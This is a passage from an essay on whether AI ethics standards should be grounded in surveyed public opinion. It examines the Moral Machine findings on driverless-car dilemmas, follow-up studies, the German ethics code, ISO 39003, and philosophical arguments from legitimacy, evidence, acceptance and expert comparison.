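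The preferences for sparing the young and people of high status are much weaker in the Eastern cluster and stronger in the Southern one. Southern countries also favour women and fit people more strongly than the other clusters do, but their preference for humans over pets is weaker. Only the weak preference for pedestrians and the moderate preference for the law-abiding are about equally strong in all three clusters.

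The cluster names suggest more division than the data show, since most of these preferences differ in strength, not direction. Edmond Awad, the lead author, told the Austrian Academy of Sciences that people in East Asia and the Middle East also spared the young more often than the old, though by a smaller margin. Putting the effects on a common scale adds to the impression of division, because small differences on a weak preference then count as much as large differences on a strong one. Sample sizes also ranged from 101 respondents in one country to 448,125 in another.

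However, a shared direction may not be enough for a rule, because people everywhere can agree on which act is worse and still disagree about whether to allow it. In a companion study on the same website, *Universals and variations in moral decisions made in 42 countries*, Awad, Dsouza and colleagues (2020) used three versions of the trolley problem, a thought experiment in which a runaway trolley will kill five workers unless someone sacrifices one person. On average across countries, 81% of participants would divert the trolley onto a track where it kills one worker, and 72% would do so if the trolley stops only because it hits the worker. Just 51% would push a large man off a footbridge into its path. The order of support was the same in all 42 countries, but the level varied a great deal, with Americans far more willing than Chinese or Japanese participants to sacrifice someone. With an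 average of 51% and that much variation, pushing the man almost certainly has majority support in some countries and not in others.

Some of the country patterns also raise doubts about what the Moral Machine measured. Visitors from countries with greater economic inequality more strongly preferred to spare people of high status. Awad and colleagues take such correlations as a sign that the data are reliable, and the correlations probably do show that visitors weren't clicking at random. But one explanation the researchers offer is that everyday inequality influences people's moral preferences. If so, a standard built on those preferences would reproduce that inequality in how driverless cars choose whom to spare.

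### What the researchers claimed for policy

"The Moral Machine Experiment" calls the three strongest preferences (for humans, for more lives and for the young) "essential building blocks for machine ethics", but immediately offers a weaker alternative, that policymakers should at least consider these topics. By the end of the article, the preferences are only a starting point for debate, and policymakers remain free to reject them. This is a more careful position than the plan for programming cars by referendum that critics have sometimes taken the study to be.

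"The Moral Machine Experiment" says that policymakers need not follow public opinion on sparing children, and that public preferences should not necessarily be "the primary arbiter of ethical policy". It also says that its data should not be treated as "the final word on societal preferences", because respondents selected themselves. Most were college-educated men in their twenties or thirties, and only 27% of those who gave their details were women.

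The researchers tried to correct for this in the United States by reweighting visitors to match the population on gender, age, income and education. The results kept their direction and order, except for the weak preference between pedestrians and passengers. The researchers also argued that their visitors resemble the people likely to buy driverless cars first. That helps manufacturers learn what customers will accept, but the cars can also kill pedestrians who never bought one or visited the website.

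### The clash with the German ethics code

When the study came out, Germany was the only country with official guidelines for the choices a driverless car makes in an unavoidable crash. A government commission on automated and connected driving had issued them in 2017.

Two of the German code's rules bear on the survey. Rule 7 puts human life above animal life, which matches the visitors' strongest preference. Rule 9 is harder to reconcile with the results. It accepts that general programming to reduce the number of injuries "may be justifiable", which leaves some room for the preference for saving more lives, but it also forbids offsetting victims against one another. Any distinction by age, gender, or physical or mental constitution is "strictly prohibited", which rules out the survey's third-strongest preference, for sparing the young, along with the weaker preferences for women and the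 fit.

Awad and colleagues warned that a government that gives children no special status will have to explain why, and will face a "strong backlash" when a driverless car sacrifices a child. They did not say that Germany should change the rule. Their prediction depends on the survey having measured public preferences accurately.

Germany kept to its position. *How to Regulate Moral Dilemmas Involving Self-Driving Cars* (Kirchmair, 2023) describes how the commission's report prepared the way for the Autonomous Driving Act of 2021, which forbids programming that weighs human lives by personal characteristics. The act gives less guidance on other dilemmas, such as choosing between one life and several, and Paulo and colleagues consider German regulation of such cases still ambiguous.

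### Objections from method, human rights and tort law

Some objections concern the scenarios. Visitors sat at a screen, under no time pressure, and judged strangers whose fates they knew for certain. A real car would have to act on probabilities. It might mistake a short adult for a child, and it could not tell a doctor from a criminal. The scenarios also start too late, after the brakes have failed, but much of the ethics of driving lies in slowing down early enough to avoid having to choose. Hardly any of the visitors had ridden in a driverless car, so their views may change with experience.

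Awad and colleagues accept that the certainty in the scenarios is technologically unrealistic and say they needed it to keep the project manageable. Paulo and colleagues offer a better defence, which is that researchers often use an artificial scenario to compare it with a second one that differs in a single respect. If large populations respond differently to the two, the difference reveals something about their moral thinking, even though neither event would ever happen. This works well as a defence of the psychology but is less help to an engineer, who has to program the car for uncertain situations.

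The human rights objection is about equal protection. Article 2 of the European Convention on Human Rights requires the law to protect everyone's right to life, and Article 14 forbids discrimination in the enjoyment of the Convention's rights. Suppose a child and an old man step in front of a car that can avoid only one of them. With a human driver, each has some chance of surviving, but if the manufacturer has programmed a driverless car always to spare the child, the old man loses his chance because of his age. On this view, a state that permits such programming fails to protect the two lives equally, whatever the majority prefers.

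Article 14 does not mention age, but its list of grounds ends with "other status", which could include it. The objection is strong against any fixed rule that sorts people by personal features. It is weaker against a rule to save the larger number, because nobody belongs to the smaller group by birth or age.

Tort law, which determines who pays for wrongful harm, presents a more practical problem. In a country where most people want cars to spare the elderly, a manufacturer might program its cars to do so. If one of them killed a child and the parents sued for negligence, the manufacturer could reply that a survey of a million people approved of the programming. That would probably be a poor defence, at least in English law. Courts judge negligence by what a reasonable person would have done, and in *Healthcare at Home v The Common Services Agency* (2014), the UK Supreme Court held that this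 is a legal standard for the court to apply, and that testimony from actual reasonable people about what they would have done is "beside the point". The programming might strengthen the parents' case, since it made the death of some child foreseeable. Legislators could protect the manufacturer by approving the rule in advance, but the parents might then have nobody to sue.

Legislators can also change the law deliberately. Paulo and colleagues note that in a democracy they may draw on public preferences when they do, as long as the result respects constitutional rights. The tort argument therefore rules out using a survey to excuse a manufacturer, but it doesn't establish that lawmakers should ignore the survey.

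### Adding the option to treat people equally

In *Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles*, Bigman and Gray (2020) questioned an assumption behind all of these objections, that people want the car to favour the young. The Moral Machine made visitors choose whom to kill, so those who thought age or gender should make no difference had no direct way to say so.

Bigman and Gray recruited samples in the United States and the United Kingdom that roughly matched each country's population by age, gender and ethnicity, and analysed answers from 2,352 people. They asked how manufacturers should program cars, taking one feature at a time. Half the participants, chosen at random, got two options, such as killing children to save elderly people or the reverse. The other half could also choose to treat the lives of both groups equally.

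A second study, with 843 Americans from an online panel, tested whether people had picked the third option only because it didn't mention killing. In this version, the car would decide whom to save and whom to kill without considering personal features.

| Choice | Two options only | With "treat equally" | With the reworded third option |
|---|---|---|---|
| Children or the elderly | 96.1% save children | 77.3% equal, 22.2% children | 61.1% equal, 38.8% children |
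| Women or men | 87.7% save women | 97.9% equal | 92.6% equal |
| More lives or fewer | 99.6% save more | 39.7% equal, 60.0% more | 17.9% equal, 81.6% more |

The first column replicates the Moral Machine's pattern in much better samples, so the unusual mix of people who visited the website doesn't explain its results, at least in these two countries. In that column, 96% of the public wanted cars to save children, but only 22% of a comparable group did when they could choose equality instead. Nearly all of the apparent consensus, which could have persuaded a committee that the matter was settled, therefore came from leaving that option out.

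In *Reply to: Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles* (2020), Awad and colleagues answered that the new question was also biased, because "treat equally" sounds pleasant. They argued that fewer people would choose this option if it were described, just as accurately, as having the car "indiscriminately kill children and elderly people". Bigman and Gray's own rewording supports the point, since it reduced the share choosing equality by 16 to 27 percentage points for half of the questions.

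The researchers also had unpublished data from nine sliders, one for each factor, that Moral Machine visitors could adjust after their 13 dilemmas. The midpoint meant giving both sides equal weight. Among the 585,531 visitors who moved at least one slider, most still leaned clearly towards humans, more lives, the young and the law-abiding. For gender, fitness, pedestrians and staying on course, the most common setting was the midpoint. People had favoured the executive over the homeless person in the dilemmas, but on the social status slider they most often chose to treat the two equally. The researchers conceded that the dilemmas may have exposed a bias that people wouldn't want anyone to act on.

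The slider results are weaker evidence than they appear. Each slider started at a position the website had estimated from the visitor's earlier choices, and Paulo and colleagues suspect that people were reluctant to contradict those choices. The visitors were also the same self-selected group as before.

Despite their dispute, both teams found that people, when given the option to say so, want cars to ignore gender, fitness and status. Both also found that most people want to save the larger group. The teams disagree mainly about age.

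### What "equally" means

Wanting a driverless car to treat a child and an old man equally doesn't determine what the car should do. *Impartiality Preferences in Sacrificial Moral Dilemmas Involving Autonomous Vehicles* (Paulo, Kirchmair and Bigman, 2025) argues that most people have impartiality in mind, meaning that certain facts about the victims must not influence the decision. The car still needs a decision rule, and several are compatible with impartiality. It could choose at random, alternate between the two kinds of victim from one accident to the next, or stay on course.

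These rules can have very different results. Suppose a car will kill a mother and her child if it stays on course, only the child if it swerves left, and only the mother if it swerves right. Staying on course is impartial but kills both. Choosing at random among all three options is also impartial, but kills both a third of the time. To avoid the unnecessary death impartially, the car has to combine two rules, first ruling out the option that kills more people and then choosing at random between swerving left and swerving right.

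The three researchers put concrete rules like these to 102 people, who could choose to save one person, save the other, or follow the impartial rule offered in that dilemma. Participants picked the impartial rule 90% of the time when the choice was between a man and a woman, 74% for a doctor and a homeless person, and 41% for a child and an elderly person. Across all the dilemmas, staying on course was the most popular impartial rule (76%), ahead of random choice (67%) and alternation (61%).

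On age, the majority has changed sides again. Support for saving the child was 96% with two options, 22% with a favorably worded third option, 39% with a blunter one and 59% with a concrete one. These differences should not all be attributed to wording, because the samples also differ, and the last is far too small to settle anything. But a committee that wanted public backing for either rule on age could cite a respectable study. On gender, people chose equal treatment about nine times in ten in every format that offered it. A committee should look for this kind of stability, although the evidence for it so far comes only from small studies, mainly of British and American participants.

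### Ordinary traffic instead of crashes

Crashes that force a choice between two lives are rare, but every car constantly distributes risk among road users. A car that leaves more room when overtaking a cyclist, for example, moves closer to oncoming traffic. In *The risk ethics of autonomous vehicles*, Krügel and Uhl (2022) call this a continuous trolley problem and argue that a simple rule such as "hit the brakes" won't eliminate it. Their survey used interactive pictures of traffic and a representative sample in Germany. Participants' preferred manoeuvres differed significantly from those that would merely avoid collisions.

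The same two researchers have since run an experiment with almost 11,000 people in eight culturally different countries. In *The global consensus on the risk management of autonomous driving*, Krügel and Uhl (2025) report that preferences were "strikingly similar" across cultures. In every country, the vast majority of participants departed from the principle of minimizing the probability of an accident.

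This is some of the best evidence for a global consensus on driverless cars, and it is more relevant to everyday engineering than the Moral Machine. Eight countries are a small part of ISO's membership, though, and after the dispute over the third option, it would be sensible to wait for someone to repeat the experiment with different questions. Still, people from different cultures seem to agree more when distributing small risks than when picking victims.

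### ISO 39003

In July 2023, ISO published its own guidance on ethical considerations for fully driverless cars, *Road traffic safety (RTS)* (ISO 39003). In the introduction, ISO calls for cars whose driving matches the "general ethical beliefs, needs, and desires of humanity", with some room for local differences. This is close to the position of those who support measured consensus.

The scope, however, limits the standard to process guidance. The document lists aspects of a car's behaviour that a designer may consider, so that nobody overlooks the important ones, and manufacturers can choose to certify themselves against it. It "does not set requirements for the outcomes of ethical decisions" or offer guidance on methodology.

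The recommended framework consists of a purpose, values, principles and processes. The purpose is to make roads safer for everyone, and the recommended values are the universal values of the United Nations, such as human dignity. Principles mark the boundary between good and bad decisions, and processes build ethics into a company's governance and daily work. ISO describes its examples of values, principles and processes as "universally acceptable" but allows countries, societies and organisations to change them. A clause under "driving action policies" covers unavoidable collisions with other road users, but given the standard's scope, it can't require a particular result. Apparently one manufacturer could give children priority, another could ignore age, and both could certify that they had considered the matter properly.

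The published text doesn't establish whether the committee tried and failed to agree on whom a car should spare. It gives two partial reasons for its form: the framework is meant to be flexible enough for "multicultural perspectives", and the document doesn't have the technical precision to prescribe specific controls. Other explanations are at least as plausible. The committee works on management systems for road safety, and such committees normally produce guidance on processes. Its members may have thought an outcome rule legally risky, or pointless while cars can't reliably tell a person's age, or they may never have discussed one. Only the drafts, comments and minutes could settle this. The committee's agreement on a document without outcome rules therefore doesn't show that the world could not agree on any.

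ISO also presents the document as a framework for a later standard on "ethical and societally accepted driving policy", which could still set rules on outcomes.

Governments have mostly written rules about safety in general. *A Review of Conceptualizations of Safety and Risk in Current Automated Driving* (2025) compared the rules of the UN, the EU, Germany and the UK for approving highly automated vehicles. The UN and the EU define safety technically, as the absence of unreasonable risk, and concentrate on death and physical injury. The UK's Automated Vehicles Act is the most consistent of the four, though generic. The German ordinance is ambiguous, sometimes appearing to require no risk at all and sometimes only no unreasonable risk.

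*Risk Assessment of Autonomous Driving* (2026) concludes that no universally accepted moral framework can guide a driverless car's decisions, though it acknowledges that its analysis draws mainly on Western philosophy and English-language scholarship. Somebody still has to decide what makes a risk unreasonable. Awad gave the Austrian Academy of Sciences an example that doesn't involve a trolley problem: if driverless cars turn out to be much safer than human drivers, but 90% of their accidents involve cyclists, should they be on the road? Limiting only the total number of accidents does not answer that question.

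## Whether agreement is a reason to adopt a rule

Even if a committee finds a rule that large majorities favour in every country, however pollsters word the question, it still needs a reason to adopt the rule, because majority support doesn't by itself show that a standard should require something. People who hope for shared values often don't give such a reason. In an interview with Shao (2026), *AI ethics should reflect common values of humanity, says UK AI expert*, the Oxford computer scientist Nigel Shadbolt said that people "share a common set of values" and hoped that societies could agree on some of them for AI, but that agreement would still need the same justification.

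Supporters of measured consensus make four arguments, which use public opinion in different ways. Robinson (2023), in *Moral disagreement and artificial intelligence*, illustrates the difference with two examples. In the first, Alice thinks the cinema is open and Bob thinks it is closed. A machine planning their evening can use their opinions as evidence, and if it already knows that the cinema is closed, it can ignore Alice's. In the second, Carla wants to go skiing and Dan wants to go snorkelling. Neither is mistaken, so the machine has to find a compromise in which both wishes count. Robinson argues that moral disagreement is harder because it isn't obvious whether to weigh people's opinions as evidence, look for a fair compromise, or just apply a moral theory.

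### A say for the people who live under a rule

The argument from legitimacy treats opinions as claims to a share in the decision:

1. People who have to live under a rule should have a say in it.
2. People have to live under AI ethics standards.
3. Answering a survey is a way of having a say.
4. So standards bodies should give weight to what surveys find.

Most people will grant premise 1. Gabriel's *Artificial Intelligence, Values and Alignment* (2020) links majority voting to autonomy, since more people live under rules they have endorsed, and to equality, since each person gets one vote. Steingrüber and Baum (2025), in *Justifications for Democratizing AI Alignment and Their Prospects*, explain why having a say matters most when nobody can prove which moral view is right. Proof that a rule was correct would justify imposing it. Without proof, supporters of democratic methods hope that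 giving people a say can justify the rule instead. The claim that everyone should get an equal say is itself a moral claim, which some of the people affected may reasonably reject. But handing the decision to experts also rests on a moral claim, so this objection doesn't favour experts.

Premise 2 holds for standards that succeed, even though standards are voluntary. Steingrüber and Baum imagine an AI assistant that refuses, on moral grounds, to buy you meat. If you can easily use another assistant or walk to the butcher, the assistant isn't coercing you, just as a vegan supermarket isn't. Coercion begins when that assistant becomes the normal way to shop. They suggest preventing this by keeping several AIs with different values on the market. An international standard works against that variety because its purpose is to make products more alike, and once a law or a large buyer requires it,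 the alternatives start to disappear. The premise holds most clearly for people who never chose the product, such as job applicants whom an employer screens with AI.

The weak point is premise 3, that answering a survey amounts to having a say. Baderin (2013), in *Political Theory, Public Opinion and Real Politics*, discusses a thought experiment by the philosopher David Estlund in which the state reads everyone's preferences with electrodes and installs the candidate most people prefer, without holding an election. Estlund thinks this would be undemocratic, even though most people get the candidate they prefer. He compares it to a friend inviting you to dinner merely because you would like it, after you asked them not to invite you for that reason. The friend has given you what you want but disregarded what you said.

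Baderin adds the real case of Australia's 1999 referendum, in which voters rejected a republic although the proposal had won strong support in a research exercise where participants first heard a range of arguments. The exercise may well have measured Australians' preferences more accurately than the vote did. A government that followed the exercise would still have acted undemocratically, because on this view legitimacy comes from honouring what people decide, not from knowing what they would like.

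Survey answers fall even further short of consent. To consent, people have to know what they are agreeing to and be free to refuse. Someone who tells a pollster that driverless cars should spare children hasn't agreed to accept whatever the other respondents prefer. Pollsters can estimate the opinions of 50 million adults to within about three percentage points from a random sample of 1,000, but the respondents can't consent on behalf of everyone else, most of whom will never hear of the survey.

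Baderin leaves room for a democratic use of opinion research under three conditions. The research must feed into a real decision, participants must know this and intend to influence it, and the questions must match the choice that decision-makers face. Surveys asking whether people feel comfortable in a driverless car meet none of these conditions. A citizens' assembly in British Columbia came closer because it deliberated about electoral systems with a commitment that its recommendation would go to a referendum.

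A more modest version of the argument does not need premise 3. Savulescu, Gyngell and Kahane (2021), in *Collective Reflective Equilibrium in Practice (CREP) and controversial novel technologies*, hold that in a liberal democracy, a policy's fit with public preferences is some reason to adopt it, though other reasons can outweigh it. That seems right, but this reason would seldom decide the matter unless the others were closely balanced.

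### Many judges and the truth

The argument from evidence treats each opinion as a reading of something, the way a doctor treats test results:

1. When many independent judges, each more likely to be right than wrong, agree on an answer, it is probably correct.
2. People who answer surveys judge independently.
3. Each of them is more likely to be right than wrong.
4. Moral questions about AI have correct answers.
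5. So wide agreement on a rule is evidence that the rule is right.

The mathematics behind premise 1 is sound. It goes back to the jury theorem that the Marquis de Condorcet published in 1785. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) gives a modern statement. In it, a group votes between two options, one of which is correct. Each voter has the same probability *p*, greater than ½, of choosing correctly, and the voters are right or wrong independently of one another. The probability that the majority is right then increases with the size of the group (counting only odd sizes, to avoid ties) and approaches 1.

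With 101 judges, the majority is right if at least 51 of them are. The probability of that is the sum, for every *k* from 51 to 101, of

C(101, *k*) × *p*ᵏ × (1 − *p*)¹⁰¹⁻ᵏ

where C(101, *k*) is the number of ways to pick *k* judges out of 101. A normal approximation gives nearly the same answer with less work. For *p* = 0.55:

1. The expected number of correct judges is 101 × 0.55 = 55.55.
2. The standard deviation is √(101 × 0.55 × 0.45), or about 5.
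3. The dividing line between a wrong and a right majority is 50.5, which is about one standard deviation below the expected number.
4. About 84% of a normal distribution lies above that line.

If 101 people are each only slightly more accurate than a coin toss, their majority is right about 84% of the time. With 1,001 people, the figure is above 99%.

The theorem also implies that adding judges makes the majority less reliable when each judge is more likely to be wrong than right. If each judge is right with probability 0.45, a majority of 101 judges is right only about 16% of the time, and a majority of 1,001 almost never. On a question that people tend to get wrong, a global survey would be a worse guide than one person picked at random.

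Survey respondents are unlikely to have the independence that premise 2 requires. Even a secret ballot doesn't ensure it, because people who never influence one another can still be misled by the same information. Suppose that the information in circulation is good on three-quarters of questions and misleading on the rest, and that each judge is right with probability 0.6 when it is good and 0.4 when it is misleading. The average is still 0.55, but 101 judges now reach a correct majority only 74% of the time. Adding more judges can't raise that above 75%, because on the misleading questions a larger group is more likely to choose the wrong answer. This is a simple case of a later theorem by Franz Dietrich and Kai Spiekermann, which shows that a very large group is only as reliable as the information its members share. The 40 million choices in the Moral Machine therefore add hardly any moral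 evidence to what a few thousand could have supplied.

Opinions about AI have many shared causes. People in different countries watch the same films about robots and read about the same crashes, and within a country they often share a language, a school system and a religion. Some causes may affect the whole species. *Evolutionary Debunking and Value Alignment* (Dale and Saad, 2024) examines arguments that use the evolutionary origins of our values to cast doubt on them. A preference for saving the young, for instance, might be widespread because it helped our ancestors leave descendants, whether or not it is right. People could also create a shared cause on purpose. *Manipulating Aggregate Societal Values to Bias AI Social Choice Ethics* (Baum, 2024) warns that someone could manipulate a society's values to influence the AI systems that follow them. A standard based on polls would create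 the same incentive.

Supporters of the argument can respond by looking for agreement among people with different influences. Savulescu and colleagues note that philosophers often give an intuition more credit when members of different cultures hold it, provided nobody has shown it to be a bias. A committee should therefore learn more from a few thousand respondents in ten dissimilar societies than from ten million in one. Comparing societies doesn't rule out influences that everyone shares, such as evolution, but those would distort ethicists' judgement too.

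Premise 3, that people are more often right than wrong, is hard to test. We can check a weather forecaster's record against the weather, but to measure how often people answer moral questions correctly, we would already need to know the correct answers, and then we wouldn't need the survey. Even a small error in the estimate matters, because the majority of a large crowd is nearly always right if each person is right 55% of the time, and nearly always wrong if the figure is 45%. We can still look for signs of incompetence, such as answers that change with the order of the options. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, discussion usually helps people reach correct answers because they pool what they know, though groups sometimes spread errors or follow a bad leader.

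Finally, if moral questions have no correct answers, as some philosophers believe, agreement can't be evidence of one. But for Premise 4, the theorem needs only a standard that exists before the vote and doesn't depend on the result. A standard that a society has already built up through its shared commitments would qualify, even if no moral facts exist independently of all human thought.

Relying on both the legitimacy argument and the evidence argument creates a further difficulty. Baum (2020), in *Social Choice Ethics in Artificial Intelligence*, points out that people who favour aggregating everyone's views often do so to avoid imposing any moral view in advance. But to claim that crowds give *better* answers, they need a standard of what is better other than the crowd's own opinion, or the claim is circular.

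### Rules that people reject

The argument from acceptance is practical, and it doesn't depend on whether the public is right:

1. A standard does good only if people and companies follow it.
2. People evade rules that they reject, or get them repealed.
3. Surveys show in advance which rules people will reject.
4. So standards bodies should give weight to what surveys find.

Savulescu and colleagues cite an earlier study of driverless cars, by members of the Moral Machine group, that supports premise 2 and undermines premise 3. About 76% of participants preferred cars that would save the most lives in a crash, even if that meant sacrificing the passenger. But when participants rated their willingness to buy a car on a scale up to 100, the median was 19 for one that would sacrifice them and 50 for one that would protect them and their families. They also said they would be less likely to buy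 a driverless car if the government required it to save the most lives. These are only stated intentions, but if people acted on them, a rule that three-quarters of participants endorsed could keep safer cars off the road.

A committee worried about acceptance should therefore ask people what they would buy, use or put up with, rather than what they think is right. Better still, it could run a trial and watch what they do.

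Institutions and officials can also keep a rule that the public dislikes, or quietly weaken one that remains law. Baderin describes the American tax on large inheritances, which has survived decades of unpopularity. In 2006 Republicans tried to cut it sharply in a bill that also included a popular rise in the minimum wage, but Democrats in the Senate blocked the bill. Meanwhile, the Bush administration had found it easy to weaken the tax by reducing the staff who enforced it.

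This example points to a difficulty with using the acceptance argument to support measured *consensus*, because the argument gives people weight according to their power to obstruct. The few companies that make a product can defeat a voluntary standard by refusing to follow it, while a million pedestrians who object may be able to do very little. The committee has good reason to find out what the companies will accept, but that reason doesn't depend on how many people agree.

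Resistance can also change. Savulescu and colleagues argue that if the public won't buy more ethical cars, governments can offer incentives or even compel people, as they do with other problems in which each person gains by leaving the sacrifice to others. Standards bodies have no such powers, so they have to give public acceptance more weight than legislatures do.

### If nobody asks the public

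The last of the four arguments compares measured consensus with what would happen without it:

1. Every AI ethics standard contains moral choices.
2. If standards bodies don't use evidence of public opinion, companies and experts will make those choices according to their own values.
3. Companies and experts have no better claim to make them than the public does.
4. So standards bodies should give weight to what surveys find.

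Gong (2026) points out in *AI is not value–neutral* that even a company that wants a neutral model must have someone decide what neutrality means, and argues that the values in these systems shouldn't be "dictated by a few". It is hard to deny that standards also depend on value judgments. For example, a rule that tells developers to test for bias against women and older people reflects a view about which kinds of bias matter.

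Surveys may not keep experts' values out. Baum argues that there is no single "view of society" to discover. Researchers have to decide whose opinions to include, how to elicit them and how to combine them. About a quarter of the world's people are under 15, and nearly all polls leave them out. Future generations can't answer, though they will live with the results. In Baum's example, a driverless car learns how fast to drive from its passengers, who gain from a quicker journey. The pollution affects everyone else, but only the passengers' values count. Whoever designs a survey makes similar choices about whose values to count, so the design can reflect an expert's own values.

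That is a serious problem, but other people can read a questionnaire, object to it and rerun it with changes, which they can't do with committee members' private intuitions, even when the members agree. Bigman and Gray did this with the Moral Machine by adding the option to treat people equally, and most of the apparent support for saving children disappeared.

A committee of experts that ignored the public would risk replacing the tyranny of the majority with "the tyranny of the unusual few". Experts have studied the question, so they may seem to have a better claim to decide than premise 3 allows. Savulescu and colleagues accept that we should expect policymakers to be better informed and more competent moral judges than most people, but they note that ethicists disagree about even the simplest trolley problem. Utilitarians, who want the greatest total good, would divert the trolley to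 kill one person instead of five, while some philosophers who believe in strict moral duties would not. A strict egalitarian should presumably flip a coin to give all six people the same chance. The wording of a case also sways philosophers' intuitions.

Estlund grants that some people know better than others, but he still objects to rule by experts. He asks them, "what makes you boss?" Reasonable people disagree about who the moral experts are, and until they agree, nobody's expertise entitles them to rule. Likewise, even if pollsters know better than anyone what the public thinks, that doesn't authorise them to decide on its behalf.

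Steingrüber and Baum point to methods experts can use to decide under moral uncertainty, such as maximising expected choiceworthiness, which William MacAskill, Krister Bykvist and Toby Ord defend. The decision-maker assigns a probability to each moral theory, multiplies it by an option's value under that theory, adds up the results and picks the option with the highest total. Suppose an expert gives a 60% probability to a theory on which rule A is one point better than rule B, and 40% to a theory on which rule B is five points better than rule A. Rule A gains 0.6 × 1 = 0.6 and rule B gains 0.4 × 5 = 2, so the expert should choose rule B despite thinking that rule A is probably better. The method lets experts act without claiming certainty. But someone still has to choose the probabilities and put the theories' values on a common scale, and people who doubt the experts will doubt those choices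 too.

The comparison with companies and experts is also incomplete, because elected legislatures, courts and human rights law can supply values too. The argument is a good case against ignoring the public, but it doesn't show that surveys are the best way to listen. Steingrüber and Baum themselves lean towards combining expert judgement with public participation.

### From what people think to what is right

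Some objections apply to any use of public opinion in ethics. The oldest comes from the Scottish philosopher David Hume. In *A Treatise of Human Nature* (1739–40), Hume complained that writers on morality start with claims about what *is* the case and move, without explanation, to claims about what *ought* to be. "Seventy per cent of people think cars should spare the young" is a claim about what is the case, even though the opinion it reports contains a "should", so nothing about how cars ought to behave follows from it alone.

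Hume's point is that we can't infer that a rule is right simply because most people favour it. A survey can support a rule only when combined with a moral claim, which the rule's supporters then have to defend. This doesn't defeat the four arguments, because each states or assumes a premise about what ought to be done. The legitimacy argument depends on the claim that people should have a say, the acceptance argument on the assumption that a standard should do some good, and the evidence argument on the assumption that committees should follow the evidence about what is right.

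A harder problem is that majorities have been wrong before. Slavery and the subordination of women had wide support for centuries, and almost universal support in some places. *A Word on Machine Ethics* (2021) makes this objection to a computer model trained on crowdsourced moral judgements. Societies abandoned such views partly because people argued against them, and a model that reproduces the average judgement leaves no room for anyone to contest it. A standard that made today's average opinion permanent would have the same defect.

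Defenders of public opinion can answer that the past "consensus" on slavery was never properly measured, because it left out the opinions of enslaved people, and that a poll including them would have had a different result. They can add that experts did no better, since Aristotle defended slavery. Both answers have some merit, but neither solves the problem. A group can be counted and still be outvoted, and some members of an oppressed group may accept their lower status.

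In *The Subjection of Women* (1869), John Stuart Mill allowed that wide acceptance of a practice can create a strong presumption in its favour if people adopted or kept it after experience of the alternatives. The rule of men over women failed this test because no society had tried anything else and none had chosen the arrangement by deliberation. By the same test, global agreement about companion chatbots or driverless cars creates only a weak presumption, because most of the world's opinions about them come from people who have tried neither the technology nor any alternative way of regulating it.

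Deprivation can shape what people say they want. The philosopher Jon Elster called this the problem of sour grapes, after the fable of the fox who decides that grapes he can't reach are sour. The economist Amartya Sen cited a health survey conducted near Calcutta in 1944, the year after the Bengal famine. Nearly half of the widowers described their health as poor or indifferent, but hardly any of the widows did, although widows were typically more deprived. Similarly, workers whose employers have always watched them may tell a pollster that monitoring software doesn't bother them. For reasons like these, *Justice After Identity* (Neuman, 2026) treats human preferences as evidence for how AI should behave but not as "its final standard".

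This objection is easy to abuse, because anyone can dismiss an inconvenient opinion by calling it a product of oppression. A committee should look for independent evidence that the people concerned lack something, and check whether their answers change once they learn what workers elsewhere have. If the answers don't change, it should hesitate to overrule them about their own lives.

Many people also offer opinions on things they know nothing about. In an American experiment that Baderin describes, about a third of respondents gave a view on whether to repeal the Public Affairs Act of 1975, which never existed. Questions about an unfamiliar AI system are likely to get the same kind of answer. Researchers can reduce the problem by first asking people whether they have an opinion. On many political issues, this increases the number who admit that they don't by 20 to 30%.

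Another remedy is to let people learn about a question and discuss it before they are polled. Baderin reports on a British workshop on inheritance tax where participants received facts and heard arguments from both sides. Support for the tax rose slightly because some people who had been unsure or had said that it depended came to favor it, but outright opposition didn't change. Some opponents said that heirs should keep what their families had earned, and pointing out that the heirs hadn't earned it themselves had little effect. If that result is typical, deliberation won't produce a consensus, but it can show a committee which opinions people still hold after learning the facts.

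John Rawls proposed a more general way to handle unreliable opinions, called reflective equilibrium. A person starts with judgements about particular cases and with general principles, and revises both until they fit together. Savulescu and colleagues extend this to the public by using survey data in a deliberation that looks for coherence between people's attitudes, their behaviour and competing ethical principles. They give the data more weight where reasonable people disagree and less where ethicists largely agree, so a popular preference for one's own ethnic group would get no weight, however strong.

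Suppose a survey finds that most people want hospital scheduling software to put parents of young children ahead of other patients. A committee that favors equal treatment might first reject the idea. It then asks about a childless woman who looks after her disabled brother, and most respondents would move her up too. People apparently care about whether someone depends on the patient. The committee can now consider this principle, which neither it nor the public started with, and test it on further cases.

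Whoever runs the method could keep adjusting until the public seems to agree with the committee. Baderin's partial check is that a theorist who never yields to the public's judgements isn't really practising reflective equilibrium. In a later article, *Reflective Equilibrium*, Baderin argues that the public is especially useful for judgements about cases, because philosophers tend to judge a case by the principle they already favour. The method can use people's reasons as well as their choices. In *Eliciting normative judgments for ethically and politically legitimate policy-making*, Tsiakiri, Yeo and Savulescu criticise referendums for producing coarse results that miss the reasoning behind a vote. Most opinion polls have the same fault.

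### Authority, evidence and feasibility

Much of the dispute about measured consensus comes from confusing three roles it might play. Baderin, building on work by the political theorist Adam Swift, makes similar distinctions for political theory in general. Suppose a survey finds that 70% of the world's adults see nothing wrong with employers using software to read workers' moods from their faces. The members of a standards committee have studied the practice and think it is wrong.

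If consensus were the final authority, the committee would have to permit the software. None of the four arguments gives consensus that authority. The legitimacy argument comes closest, but it requires people to have decided something, and survey respondents have only reported a preference. A stronger view is that public opinion *makes* a rule right, which would close Hume's gap by definition. A strict version of this view implies that slavery was right wherever enough people approved of it. Baderin rejects the view because political theorists must be able to criticise unjust attitudes.

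If the committee treated the 70% as defeasible evidence, it would count unless they found a specific reason to discount it. The evidence argument supports treating it this way, though more weakly than Condorcet's figures suggest. The comparison argument adds support, because the committee's own view is also an opinion, and one held by far fewer people. So the members should ask whether they have missed something. They might find that respondents didn't know how often the software misreads people, or that workers who had experienced it answered very differently. Either finding would be a good reason to set the result aside, and the committee could publish that reason so others could dispute it.

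The acceptance argument applies to feasibility, which is what the committee can achieve. Even if the committee concludes that the software is wrong, it might expect employers to ignore a ban and so begin by requiring them to tell workers when the software is in use. A few dozen interviews with employers and the companies that sell the software would be more informative about feasibility than the 70%.

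The legitimacy argument still supports participation. It gives the committee a reason to include the monitored workers in the drafting and let them influence the text. A survey of the world's adults cannot give them that influence.

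## How majority preferences become rules for minorities

An outcome rule has to favour one side, even when surveys show that opinion is divided. Suppose 60% of people want AI tutoring programs to tell parents whenever a pupil confides a serious worry, and 40% want the programs to keep it private. If a standard requires the programs to tell parents, every program that complies will do so, even though 40% of people wanted privacy.

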